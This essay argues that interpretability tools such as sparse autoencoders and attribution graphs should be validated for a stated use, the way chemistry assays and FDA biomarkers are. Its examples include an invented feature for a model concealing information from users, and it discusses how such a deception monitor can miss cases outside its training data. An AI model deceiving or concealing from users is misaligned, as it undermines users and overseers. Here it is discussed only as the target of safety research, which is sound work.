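# Fit-for-purpose validation as a standard for interpretability tools

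## Method validation, and the interpretability tools it would be applied to

Method validation is the experimental work a laboratory does to show that a measurement method is good enough for its intended use. Chemists validate tests for glucose in blood and lead in drinking water, for example. All of these tests have some error, and a laboratory accepts one when it knows how large the errors are and can show that they are small enough for a particular use. Chemists call such a method fit for purpose.

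Mechanistic interpretability is a much younger field with its own instruments. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as the study of how a neural network's internal mechanisms relate to its behaviour. The field is needed because developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Two of its main instruments are the sparse dictionary, which rewrites a model's internal activity as a short list of labelled parts, and the circuit-tracing tool, which maps how those parts influence one another as the model produces an answer.

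Both instruments make errors, and people disagree about how to respond. One response is to wait for better instruments. The case for waiting is probably strongest in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. It argues that methods that break a network's activity into parts, without looking at the computations the network performs on that activity, will probably find "features of the activations". These parts help to describe statistical patterns in the activity, but the network's own computations may not use them. A reader could easily conclude that findings should wait, because measuring the wrong parts more carefully does not help.

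A laboratory chemist would first ask how large the error is and what the result is for. Suppose an interpretability tool gives a wrong reading one time in five. It could still be worth using to generate hypotheses that someone will then test, but it would be useless as the only evidence that a model is safe to release.

Part of the field has moved some way towards the chemist's standard of validation. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the Google DeepMind mechanistic interpretability team described its turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to work that it checks on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the problem the researchers care about. The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and designing new ones only if those fail. However, success on a proxy task shows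 only that a method helped with that task, while a validation study measures the size and kind of the method's errors, so that someone with a different problem can judge whether it will help with theirs.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that it is nearly impossible to say in advance what good the most important breakthroughs will do, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. This is a fair concern about which research to pursue. It applies less when someone proposes to rely on an interpretability tool's reading, because by then they have a use in mind and can state it.

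### How a laboratory validates a method

Eurachem's *Task Views*, web pages from a European network for analytical chemistry, define validation as showing that a measurement procedure suits its intended purpose, by determining its key performance characteristics and comparing them with requirements. The network's main handbook, *The Fitness for Purpose of Analytical Methods*, reached its third edition in 2025. Eurachem's *Guides*, the catalogue of its publications, describes the handbook as deliberately generic, with no focus on food, the environment or pharmaceuticals. That gives some reason to try it on interpretability tools, which its editors did not have in mind. A companion volume, Eurachem's *Planning and Reporting Method Validation Studies* (2025), turns the handbook into a form that laboratories fill in, arranged in the order they do the work.

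The laboratory first writes down the substance, the kind of sample, the levels it expects to find, the purpose of the measurements and the importance of the decisions that depend on them. It also has to name the measurand, the quantity it intends to measure, which may not be obvious. For copper in soil, the measurand might be all the copper present or only the amount that a particular acid extracts under stated conditions. These amounts differ, so a method that measures one correctly can be wrong about the other.

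Next it lists the performance characteristics it will study, justifies any it leaves out, and sets a target for each. Targets may come from a regulation, a product specification or the performance of a similar method already known to be adequate. Eurachem also allows a target based on the current state of the art, meaning whatever the method is capable of. Such a target deserves some suspicion, because meeting it doesn't show whether the method is adequate for its intended use.

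Somebody then approves the plan before any experiment starts, because a laboratory that sets its targets afterwards can always find a standard that its method happens to meet. The laboratory tests the finished method, since adjustments belong to an earlier stage of development. It usually tests selectivity early, because the other figures are of little value if the method responds to the wrong substance. After the experiments, the laboratory compares each result with its target, states whether the method as a whole is fit for purpose, and signs it off. It then monitors the method through quality control during routine use, and validates it again if the operating conditions change or the method has sat idle.

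How much of this a laboratory does depends on the stakes. FDA's *Bioanalytical Method Validation for Biomarkers* (2026), non-binding guidance that the US drug regulator issued in April, applies the idea to biomarkers, which are measured characteristics that indicate a bodily process or a response to treatment. A company that wants to use biomarker data as pivotal evidence for approving a drug should validate the assay fully. If the data will only help the company decide internally which candidate drug to pursue, it may choose the extent of validation itself. In either case FDA puts four questions to the method:

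1. Does it measure the intended substance, or does something else interfere?
2. How much do the measurements vary, and how accurate and precise are they?
3. Over what range are they reliable?
4. How do the collection, handling and storage of samples affect them?

The agency starts from its rules for drug assays but accepts that some of the criteria will not suit some biomarkers, and it asks companies to justify any differences. So even within medicine, the list has to be adapted to the kind of measurement.

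### The performance characteristics of a blood glucose test

Suppose a clinic tests two glucose meters five times each on a reference sample that contains 5.0 millimoles of glucose per litre (mmol/L). The first meter gives 5.3, 5.4, 5.2, 5.3 and 5.3. The second gives 4.5, 5.6, 5.1, 4.8 and 5.0.

Trueness is how close the average of a very large number of results lies to the reference value, and bias is the difference between the two. The first meter averages 5.3, so its estimated bias is +0.3, while the second averages 5.0 and shows no bias. Precision is how closely repeated measurements agree with one another. The first meter is more precise, with a standard deviation of about 0.07, compared with 0.4 for the second.

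Which meter is better depends on the use. The first is better for following a single patient from morning to evening, because its constant bias cancels when the doctor subtracts one reading from the other. It would show a real change of 0.5 that the second meter's scatter would hide. The second is better for estimating the average glucose level of a thousand people, because averaging many readings reduces scatter but not bias.

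Precision also depends on which conditions vary between measurements. Eurachem uses *repeatability* for one analyst using the same equipment over a short time, *intermediate precision* for more variable conditions within one laboratory, such as different days, and *reproducibility* for different laboratories. Unlike bias, all three can be estimated without a reference value, because they describe how closely measurements agree with each other.

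Selectivity is how well a method responds to its target without interference from similar substances. If the chemical reaction in a glucose meter also took place with maltose, another sugar, a patient with maltose in the blood would get a falsely high reading. The laboratory tests for this by comparing samples with and without the suspected interfering substance.

The working range is the interval over which results carry an acceptable uncertainty. A glucose meter might perform well between 2 and 25 mmol/L and badly above that. The detection limit is the lowest concentration the method can detect at a stated level of confidence. The laboratory estimates it from repeated measurements near zero, typically on a blank, which is a sample containing everything except the target. This limit hardly matters for glucose, since a living patient's blood always contains far more than that, and Eurachem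 accepts an indicative value when samples are well above the limit. When a laboratory tests an athlete's urine for a banned drug, the detection limit may matter more than anything else on the list.

The last two characteristics are ruggedness and measurement uncertainty. Ruggedness is a method's ability to keep performing acceptably under small changes in conditions, such as room temperature. Measurement uncertainty is the spread of values that one could reasonably assign to the quantity after a measurement. It strictly belongs to each result rather than to the method, but it reflects all the other characteristics.

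A laboratory can get every one of these right for a substance that has nothing to do with any disease. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary shared by the US drug regulator and the National Institutes of Health, therefore separates two kinds of validation. Analytical validation establishes that a test measures what its makers intended. Clinical validation establishes that the thing measured predicts or reflects something that matters to patients. Glucose, which doctors use to identify type 2 diabetes, meets both standards. Very poor analytical performance will spoil a test's clinical performance, as the working group points out, but excellent analytical performance does not guarantee clinical value.

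The same distinction applies when someone labels a part of a language model "deception". Analytical validation would test whether a tool reads that part reliably, while testing whether a high reading means the model is deceiving anyone is closer to clinical validation.

### How a sparse dictionary works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the model holds a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. Researchers treat this list as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. In a typical layer, attention moves information from one token to another, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately.

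Reading activations one neuron at a time reveals little, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in the activation space. These directions must overlap because there are more of them than dimensions.

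A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to undo the overlap. *Methodological disaster zone*, an essay on a Stanford University site, describes its job as disentangling the features so that each has its own dimension in a new and larger space. In its standard form it works in two steps. The encoder turns the activation vector x into a longer list h:

h = ReLU(Ex + b)

Training sets the matrix E and the vector b, and ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The list h may have many thousands of entries, most of them zero on any given token. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from h:

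x̂ = Dh + c

Each column of the matrix D is a direction, and together the columns make up the dictionary. The vector x̂ is the sum of these columns weighted by the entries of h, plus a constant c. A feature is a learned unit with a direction (a column of D) and an activation (the corresponding entry of h).

Training adjusts all of these quantities to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible:

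loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |hᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the features. The researcher sets its weight by choosing λ.

Suppose the activation vector is (1.2, 1.6) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions together reconstruct the vector perfectly with activations of 1.2 and 1.6, a total of 2.8. The third also reconstructs it perfectly by itself, with an activation of 2. Both solutions have zero reconstruction error, but the penalty favors the one with a single active feature because its total activation is lower.

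The penalty also makes activations read slightly low. With λ at 0.1, the activation that minimises the loss in this example is 1.95 rather than 2, because the lower value reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. This is a bias in the chemist's sense, and it comes from the design of the instrument. Newer versions use other penalties or activation functions, partly to avoid it.

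The loss does not depend on what a feature means. A person or another model labels the feature later, after looking at the texts on which it activates most strongly, and gives it a name such as "Golden Gate Bridge". The loss also does not depend on what the model goes on to do with x, which is the basis of Apollo Research's objection. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* gives the example of activations that lie along a one-dimensional curve in a ten-dimensional space. A dictionary of 500 features can approximate that curve quite well with only a few of them active at a time, although a single number, the position along the curve, would be enough to describe it.

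### From a prompt to an attribution graph

A transcoder keeps the sparse middle layer and changes the target. It takes in what goes into an MLP and tries to predict what comes out, so it imitates a step of computation, where an autoencoder copies a state. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, work from the AI company Anthropic, use a cross-layer version. For layer l, with xₗ as the model's activations there, the feature activations are

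aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

where JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest alone. The prediction for the output of that layer's MLP adds up contributions from the features of this layer and all earlier ones:

ŷₗ = D(1→l) a₁ + D(2→l) a₂ + … + D(l→l) aₗ

The loss again combines reconstruction error, summed over the layers, with a sparsity penalty. The penalty scales each feature's activation by the size of its decoder vectors, then applies the hyperbolic tangent, which levels off for large inputs. It therefore depends mostly on whether a feature is active, and little on how active it is. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with 300,000 to 30 million features.

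With a trained transcoder in hand, the route from one prompt to a graph goes as follows.

1. The researchers swap the model's MLPs for the transcoder. The result is a replacement model, whose parts are readable features. Its errors can compound from layer to layer.
2. They fix one prompt and build a local replacement model for it. They hold the attention patterns and certain scaling factors at the values these had in the original model, and at each layer and token they add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The output now matches the original exactly.
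3. They draw the nodes. These are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the candidate next tokens, and error nodes that stand for the activity added back in step 2.
4. They compute the edges. The edge from one feature to another is the activation of the source multiplied by the weight that connects the two. Because step 2 froze the other nonlinear parts of the model, the edges arriving at a feature add up exactly to its input before the threshold.
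5. They prune. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm keeps those with the most influence on the output.
6. They test the graph by perturbing features in the original model and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

The exact match in step 2 holds by construction. Ameisen and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee that the local replacement model uses the same mechanisms as the original, which is the reason for step 6. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a graph can show that unexplained activity affected the answer but not where that activity came from.

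Their running example is a prompt that introduces a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and breaks off after the first letter of its acronym. The model completes it with "DAG". In the graph, paths lead from the words Digital, Analytics and Group to features that promote the first letter of each word, and on to features that promote "DAG". The word National has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model's attention goes, which their method does not explain because it takes attention patterns as given.

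### What the laboratory's questions become

Some interpretability researchers already ask the kinds of questions chemists ask about their methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) puts the question of how much an interpretation depends on the measurement method ahead of all its other principles. *Case Study*, an undated web page on dictionary features, includes reliability, sensitivity and calibration among its criteria, and asks what activation level should count as a feature being "on". *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) calls for checks against null models, which are the field's closest equivalent to a blank. However, published work makes only part of the comparison between chemistry and interpretability, and most of the pairings in the table are proposals.

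| Performance characteristic | Blood glucose test | Sparse dictionary | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | Does another sugar raise the reading? | Does a "deception" feature also activate on sarcasm or fiction? | Does the graph pick out the mechanism behind this answer, or also parts that are active for other reasons? |
| Trueness (bias) | How far is the average reading from the reference value? | In a model with known features, how far are the dictionary's directions and activations from the real ones? | When researchers perturb a feature, is the average effect as large as the edges predict? |
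| Precision | Do repeated tests agree? | Does a second training run, with another seed, find the same features? | Does a second transcoder, or a reworded prompt, give the same main paths? |
| Blank and detection limit | What is the smallest amount that the test can tell from none? | How many convincing features appear in a network with random weights, and how rare can a concept be before the dictionary misses it? | How weak can an influence be before pruning removes it or error hides it? |
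| Working range | Between which levels are readings reliable? | For which layers, kinds of text and activation strengths? | For which prompt lengths and kinds of task? |
| Ruggedness | Does the temperature of the room matter? | Do small changes in dictionary size or in λ alter the reading? | Do small changes in the pruning threshold alter the paths? |
| Sample handling | How long can the blood stand before testing? | Does the choice of texts for training and labelling change what a feature seems to mean? | Does the choice of prompt and output token change the explanation? |
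| Measurement uncertainty | What spread of values fits this reading? | What spread of activations fits this reading? | How much of the answer runs through error nodes, pruned paths and unexplained attention? |
| Clinical validation (a separate test) | Does the level identify people with diabetes? | Does a high reading on "deception" predict deceptive behaviour? | Does the mechanism in the graph predict what the model does on new prompts? |

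## Stating what the tool is for

Few of the questions in the table can be usefully answered until somebody decides what the tool is for. A "deception" feature that also activates on sarcasm might be good enough for one job and useless for another. The FDA handles the same problem with biomarkers by asking for a context of use, a short written statement of what a measurement will be used for and under what conditions.

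When FDA qualifies a biomarker, it finds that drug developers can rely on the biomarker for a specific interpretation within a stated context. Any company may then use the biomarker in that context without FDA reviewing the supporting evidence again. The finding does not cover other uses, even ones that seem reasonable, so the wording of the stated context matters a great deal.

In FDA's *Context of Use Transcript*, a short training talk, Shashi Amur of the agency's drug evaluation centre divides the context-of-use statement into two parts. The first is a concise use statement, which names the biomarker and its purpose in drug development. The second gives the conditions for qualified use in much more detail. These may include which aspect of the biomarker the test measures, which patients or animals it applies to, and what decision follows from the result. FDA's *Context of Use* also gives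 a one-line format, a category of biomarker followed by a use. One example is a safety biomarker for detecting sudden drug-induced changes to the kidney tubules of male rats. Because the example specifies male rats, the qualification does not cover a trial in women.

### Total kidney volume

Autosomal dominant polycystic kidney disease is an inherited condition in which growing cysts slowly enlarge the kidneys. According to FDA's *Biomarker Qualification Review for Total Kidney Volume*, up to half of the people diagnosed lose kidney function over several decades, and those who reach kidney failure typically do so in their mid to late fifties. This slow decline makes drugs hard to test, because a three-year trial may end before most patients get noticeably worse, whether or not the drug works. A company would therefore like to enrol people who are likely to decline soon. Large kidneys, which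 a scan can detect, are a warning sign of that decline.

The use statement in FDA's *Qualification of Biomarker Total Kidney Volume* (2016) allows companies to use the combined volume of both kidneys, measured at the start of a trial, to select patients at high risk of a confirmed 30% decline in their estimated filtration rate, a measure of how well the kidneys work. Companies may combine the volume with the patient's age and starting filtration rate. The conditions include a minimum patient age of 12 and a validated, standardised protocol for taking and analysing the scans. FDA considers other uses individually and may ask for more data.

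Much of this wording reflects the available evidence. The consortium that applied for qualification had asked for three outcomes: the 30% decline, a 57% decline, and kidney failure. It had scans from 2,355 people. FDA's reviewers limited their own analysis to patients who resembled likely trial participants, at least 12 years old and without very advanced disease. This left 925 people and 300 cases of the 30% decline. Only 12 kidney failures in this group occurred within three years. FDA judged that there were too few of the severe outcomes to analyse over the length of a feasible trial, so the use statement leaves them out.

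The benefit was fairly modest. FDA's statisticians estimated that in a trial that already selected patients by age and filtration rate, about 9% of the placebo group would have the 30% decline within three years. Requiring a kidney volume above one litre would raise this to 11%. With that requirement, a company that needed 100 such declines in its placebo group would enrol about 910 patients instead of 1,105. However, it would have to screen about 2,450 people instead of 1,300, because many would have kidneys that were too small.

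The scans also varied in quality. About half of the patients had an MRI scan, a quarter a CT scan and a quarter an ultrasound, which is less accurate and less precise than MRI. FDA advised companies to standardise their imaging. It did not set one accuracy limit for every trial, noting that the performance needed depends on how each trial uses the volume to select patients.

It probably helped that mistakes in this use do little harm. If a trial's designers choose the wrong patients because they relied on kidney volume, they learn less than they hoped, but nobody takes an unsafe drug as a result.

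Developers who lack the data for an ambitious context can start with a limited one, gather evidence as people use the biomarker, and apply later for an expanded one. Kidney volume has since moved towards a more demanding use. In 2018 FDA accepted it as a possible primary endpoint for accelerated approval, according to C-Path (2023), a non-profit that works with regulators on such tools. The measurement is the same, but it now has to support a much stronger inference. Selecting patients requires only that people with large kidneys tend to decline. Approving a drug because it slows kidney growth raises the problem of surrogate endpoints, since slower growth must also preserve kidney function.

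### How the use sets the rigour

FDA's *Biomarker Qualification* (2018), a draft guidance, explains how the agency decides how much evidence a proposed use requires. The developer has to describe what would happen if the biomarker were wrong. For a safety biomarker, a missed warning could expose trial participants to a serious reaction, while a false warning could end the development of a good drug. FDA weighs these risks against the benefits. It can accept weaker evidence when the benefits are much larger, or when something else would limit the harm. For example, a company could run the new safety biomarker alongside its existing monitoring.

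FDA's guidance on validating biomarker assays follows the same reasoning. It calls for full validation of assays whose data support a drug's approval or the dosing instructions on its label, but lets the company decide how much to validate assays used for internal decisions.

The European Bioanalysis Forum, an industry group, was still unhappy with the January 2025 version. IQVIA's *FDA Guidance for Industry on Bioanalytical Method Validation (BMV) for Biomarkers*, a blog post from a company that runs such assays, reports two complaints, that FDA had not mentioned context of use and that it had directed companies to M10, an international guideline for drug assays that explicitly excludes biomarkers.

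The complaint is right about the wording, since the guidance never uses the phrase "context of use" and refers instead to a "fit-for-purpose approach." FDA acknowledges that M10 excludes biomarkers but keeps it as the starting point.

Stephen Lowes, who wrote the IQVIA post, sees only one possible counterargument, which is that any assay should suit its purpose, so FDA has assumed a context of use all along. The dispute may therefore be partly about words, but if a laboratory calls its assay fit for purpose without writing the purpose down, nobody else can check. Lowes also points out that the accuracy an assay needs depends on the size of the change that matters. An error of 20% would do little harm if a disease multiplies the level of a substance by ten, but it would make the test useless if the disease raises the level by 10%.

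Cowan, Kunz and Blattmann (2024), in *A European Bioanalysis Forum recommendation for requiring a context-of-use statement*, say that whoever requests the data should write the statement. In interpretability, that would be the safety team that wants to rely on a reading, since the researchers who trained the dictionary may not know how others will use it.

### Three statements for one dictionary

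Suppose a developer has trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 20 of a chat model, version 3.1, using English conversations between the model and its users. Researchers have labelled one of the autoencoder's features "concealing information from the user". The model, the feature and the numbers below are invented. FDA has no format for interpretability tools, so the statements in the table adapt its format for biomarkers.

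| | Suggesting hypotheses | Flagging conversations | Supporting a release decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use statement | Exploratory tool to suggest which concepts the model uses when it gives a misleading answer | Screening tool to pick out conversations in which the model may be concealing information | Supporting evidence that the model did not conceal information during pre-release tests |
| Model and layer | Version 3.1, layer 20; the researcher may try other versions and note the change | Version 3.1 only, layer 20 | The exact weights due for release, layer 20 |
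| Input type | Any English text | English chat with real users; no code, no tasks with tools | Every kind of input in the test suite, including long tasks with tools |
| Decision | Which experiment to run next | Whether a person reads the conversation | Whether to release the model, together with behavioural tests |
| Cost of a false positive | A few days spent on an experiment that finds nothing | Wasted time, and a stranger reads a private conversation for no reason | The developer delays a safe model |
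| Cost of a false negative | A mechanism goes unnoticed for now | A harmful conversation goes unread unless another check catches it | An unsafe model reaches the public |

The same error rates can be acceptable for one use and far too high for another. Suppose the feature activates in 80% of conversations where the model conceals something, and in 1% of those where it doesn't. It would work very well for a researcher studying a few dozen misleading answers.

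Now suppose the model conceals something in 100 out of a million conversations with users. The feature flags 80 of these, along with about 10,000 innocent ones, so reviewers would have to read roughly 126 flagged conversations to find one real case. That might be worthwhile if the cases are serious and the developer has enough reviewers, but the workload can't be calculated from the 80% and 1% figures alone.

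FDA also asks developers what other tools are available for the proposed use, and the answer differs between the columns. A dictionary has an advantage when researchers don't know what they are looking for, because it gives them thousands of candidate concepts that nobody had to specify in advance. People who flag conversations for concealment already know what they are looking for, so they could ask another language model to read the conversations or train a simple classifier on labelled examples. The dictionary then has to do better than these alternatives, or at least catch cases they miss.

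The release decision depends most heavily on false negatives, because the developer wants to treat an inactive feature as evidence that the model isn't concealing anything. Suppose the model conceals something in five of the test conversations. If the feature misses each one independently with a probability of 20%, it will miss all five only about once in 3,000 times (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). But the misses may well share a cause. If the model represents concealment differently during long tasks with tools, and the dictionary was trained only on chat, the feature could miss all five.

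### Why the conditions must name the data

Something similar has already happened with a feature for refusal. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 experiment in which Kissane and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a single model. Chat-formatted data produced a feature connected with refusing requests, but Lee and colleagues report that the feature failed to generalise when the model received ordinary web text.

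A likely reason is that web pages contain few passages in which an assistant refuses a request, so a direction for refusal would do little to improve a sparse autoencoder's dictionary trained on them. Such a direction would be more useful in a dictionary trained on chats, but what that dictionary learns from chats may not apply to other kinds of text.

A statement that named only the model and the layer would not have revealed the problem, since the model was the same throughout. The conditions have to include both the dictionary's training text and the text people will use it on, which can easily differ. In the invented example, the developer trained its dictionary on chats, so the chat-flagging use at least matches the training data. The release use also covers tasks with tools, and the developer would need separate evidence that the feature works there.

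The choice of data can also leave the meaning of a feature undecided. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor", and a neuron that causes it to choose the masculine form. In their toy training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might respond to doctors, in which case the model is inferring a person's gender from their profession, or it might respond to men, in which case the model may only be using the gender given in the sentence. More data of the same kind can't distinguish these readings, because both fit all of it. Distinguishing them requires a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor or a doctor who isn't a man.

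The concealment feature could have the same problem. If researchers labelled it using only examples from spy novels, it might simply be a feature for spy novels. So it makes sense for the conditions to specify the texts used for labelling too.

### Rewriting a claim about internal features

Developers publish a system card with a new model, a document that describes its abilities and the results of safety tests. Suppose that one contained this invented sentence:

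> Features related to deception were not elevated during our alignment tests.

It is hard to know what to do with such a claim. A reader can't tell which features the developer looked at, what would have counted as elevated, or whether the features would have responded if the model had been deceptive. With a context of use and some evidence, also invented, it might become:

> We measured one feature, labelled "concealing information from the user", at layer 20 of version 3.1 during 400 English test conversations. The feature crossed our preset threshold in three of them, and we found no concealment when we read those three. It had crossed the same threshold in 160 of 200 other conversations in which we had instructed the model to hide a fact. We trained the dictionary on chat data and have not checked this feature on tasks with tools. We use the result only to support our behavioural tests,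 and would not release the model based on it alone.

The new version is longer and claims less, but people can now argue with it. For instance, the model hid facts in the 200 conversations because someone told it to. A critic could test whether a model that hides something on its own initiative uses the same feature. If it doesn't, the figure of 160 out of 200 would be too optimistic. Lee and colleagues ask for claims that a targeted test or intervention could in principle prove wrong.

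### How qualification works in practice

Few biomarkers get through FDA's qualification programme. *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026), a white paper from the advocacy organisation Friends of Cancer Research, counts 61 projects that had entered it by July 2025, of which eight had reached qualification. About half of the 61 had not got past the first stage, a letter of intent, and the organisation's *Data-Driven Insights* adds that only four had been withdrawn or rescinded, so the 87% that had not qualified should not all be counted as failures. More worryingly, FDA had reviewed all eight qualified biomarkers under an older process, before Congress set up the present one in 2016.

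The numbers have improved a little. FDA (2026) listed 11 qualified biomarkers at the start of January, with 63 projects in development. Singh Deo (2026) reports in *FDA Updates DDT Metrics* that the number of qualified biomarkers was still 11 at the end of July.

The process is also slow. According to Friends of Cancer Research, developers take a median of 32 months after FDA accepts a letter of intent to submit their plan for the supporting studies. An AI developer may have replaced its model several times by then. Copying the whole procedure for interpretability tools would therefore make little sense, even if its central statement is worth borrowing.

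FDA accepts many biomarkers by another route, for a single drug's development programme and on the evidence from that programme. This can be faster, but the company often keeps the evidence private, so others have to start again. Much the same would happen if a developer validated a dictionary privately for each new model.

Widening a context is difficult too. Friends of Cancer Research complains that FDA gives developers little guidance on how to do it, and that they may have to repeat much of the original work. It proposes attaching the context to the biomarker instead of the test that measures it. A laboratory that replaced an older genetic test with a newer one would then validate the new test but keep the evidence that the gene matters to patients. This would be harder for a dictionary feature, because a gene exists whichever test a laboratory uses, whereas a feature is part of one particular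 dictionary. Somebody would have to show that a feature in the new dictionary is the same as the one in the old dictionary.

In *Biomarkers in Medicines Development*, Hendrikse, Llinares Garcia and colleagues (2022) reviewed 77 biomarker procedures at the European Medicines Agency between 2008 and 2020. Nine ended in a qualification opinion. They then searched a clinical trial registry to see how people used the biomarkers after qualification.

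In one opinion, from 2011, the agency qualified the combination of low amyloid beta and high tau, two proteins in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord, as a sign that patients with mild cognitive impairment were likely to develop dementia. Hendrikse and colleagues found 26 trials that began after the opinion and selected patients by one or both proteins. Only six used the combination as the agency had qualified it. A common alternative was the ratio between the proteins, which the agency had discussed and decided not to qualify.

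The result was similar for kidney volume. Under the European opinion, trials should combine it with other factors, such as age and filtration rate, but none of the eight trials that Hendrikse and colleagues found did so. Four of these had started before the opinion came out, so they could not be expected to follow it.

The trials may still have been well designed, since, as Hendrikse and colleagues note, a biomarker may be scientifically valid in contexts that nobody has submitted to the agency. But the agency's wording was partly at fault. It had qualified "low" amyloid beta and "high" tau without giving a cut-off for either, and the trials that used the ratio set different thresholds. A developer that promises to act when a feature is "elevated" will have the same problem unless it gives a number.

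## What quantity a dictionary or circuit measures

A developer that sets a threshold for "elevated" also has to name the measurand. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.3 measurand*, an entry in the International Vocabulary of Metrology, defines it as the "quantity intended to be measured".

The third edition of the vocabulary added the word "intended" to its definition of the measurand, which the second edition had defined as the particular quantity subject to measurement. The new wording better allows for the possibility that an instrument measures a different quantity from the one people want. According to *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology*, an article on the changes, analysts therefore have to think clearly about what they are going to measure and state it at the start of any publication.

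JCGM illustrates the gap with a battery. Connecting a voltmeter draws a little current, which can lower the voltage between the terminals, so the meter shows less than the battery's voltage with nothing connected. An engineer who knows the resistances of the battery and the meter can calculate the difference and correct for it.

Interpretability tools also disturb or replace what they measure. Ablating a component puts the model into a state it might never reach by itself, and an attribution graph describes a replacement model instead of the original. Researchers may therefore measure a different quantity from the one they intended, and they have no general formula for correcting the difference.

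### Quantities that a method defines

The amount of glucose in a blood sample doesn't depend on how anyone measures it. If two laboratories use different methods and get different results, at least one of them is wrong.

Laboratories usually measure how fast an enzyme drives a chemical reaction instead of how much of the enzyme there is. Infusino explains in *Enzyme measurement standardization* that the result depends entirely on the experimental conditions, such as the pH. The same blood gives a different number under warmer or more acidic conditions, and no single set of conditions is the true one.

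Laboratories solve this by making the procedure part of the definition. JCTLM's *Glossary* (2023), from an international committee on laboratory medicine, gives the example of creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks into the blood from damaged muscle. The full name of the measurand includes the reference procedure, the type of sample (human serum) and the indicator substance whose conversion the laboratory observes. According to an international standard quoted in a paper by BIPM, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, results for a method-defined measurand are comparable only with others from the same procedure, which must be documented and widely accepted.

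A laboratory can still get a method-defined quantity wrong, for instance by running the reaction at the wrong temperature. But it makes no sense to ask whether the reference procedure itself gives the true enzyme activity, since the procedure defines "enzyme activity". Doctors find the number useful because they have learned what high values indicate about patients.

### Four candidates for the measurand

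Interpretability researchers have not agreed on a measurand. There are at least four candidates, and "error" means something different for each.

The most ambitious answer is that a dictionary measures the set of features the model really uses. On this view, the model builds its activations from a definite list of features, and training a dictionary is an attempt to recover that list, much as a glucose test is meant to find a concentration that already exists. A dictionary would be in error if it missed a feature, merged two features into one, or gave a feature the wrong direction or an activation that was too high or too low.

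A second candidate is the causal effect of a component on some output, over a stated set of inputs:

effect = average over the inputs of (score of the intact model − score with the component overwritten)

A component's measured effect, like enzyme activity, depends on the procedure used to measure it. For example, setting a component to zero might lower the model's probability of a correct answer by 30 percentage points, while setting it to its average value might lower it by 10. The figures differ because they measure effects under different procedures, not because either is wrong. A researcher who reports "the effect" without naming the procedure has therefore not fully specified the measurand. Errors would come from testing too few inputs or from a mistake in the code.

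A tool might instead detect whether a named concept is present. Metrologists, the scientists who study measurement, have only recently started to include such yes-or-no properties in their vocabulary. ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), a draft of the fourth edition, adds a chapter on them and uses "examination" where "measurement" would not fit. The errors are false positives and false negatives, and they depend on the exact concept. For example, a feature could be good at detecting text that describes a deception but poor at detecting that a model is deceiving someone.

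Finally, a dictionary or circuit could be one useful summary of possibly many. Such a summary is wrong if it doesn't serve its purpose, for example if a circuit predicts that the model will refuse a request and the model complies. Unlike two different lists of the model's true features, two very different summaries can both be correct, just as a road map and a rail map of the same city can.

### Two dictionaries for one plane

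A small invented example shows how the first candidate can run into trouble. Suppose the activations in some layer vary in only two dimensions, so that each sentence corresponds to a point on a plane. Researchers train two dictionaries with two features each. (Real dictionaries have many more features than dimensions and don't allow negative activations, but the example is simpler without these rules.)

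Dictionary A contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), which the researchers label "politeness" and "uncertainty". Dictionary B contains (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Its first feature increases with both politeness and uncertainty, so they label it "tactful evasion". Its second increases with uncertainty but decreases with politeness, so they call it "blunt doubt". A sentence at the point (1, 2) then has two descriptions:

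(1, 2) = 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1)

(1, 2) = 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.4 × (−0.8, 0.6)

According to dictionary A, the sentence is uncertain and slightly polite, while according to dictionary B, it is mostly evasive. Reconstruction error can't be used to choose between these descriptions because both dictionaries reconstruct every point on the plane with zero error.

Sparsity can sometimes favour one dictionary over another. If every sentence is either polite or uncertain but never both, all the points lie on the two axes. Dictionary A then needs one active feature for a point such as (2, 0), while dictionary B needs two, with activations of 1.2 and −1.6. But if the points form a round cloud that looks the same from every direction, rotating the dictionary doesn't change the distribution of activations, so the activations provide no evidence for either dictionary.

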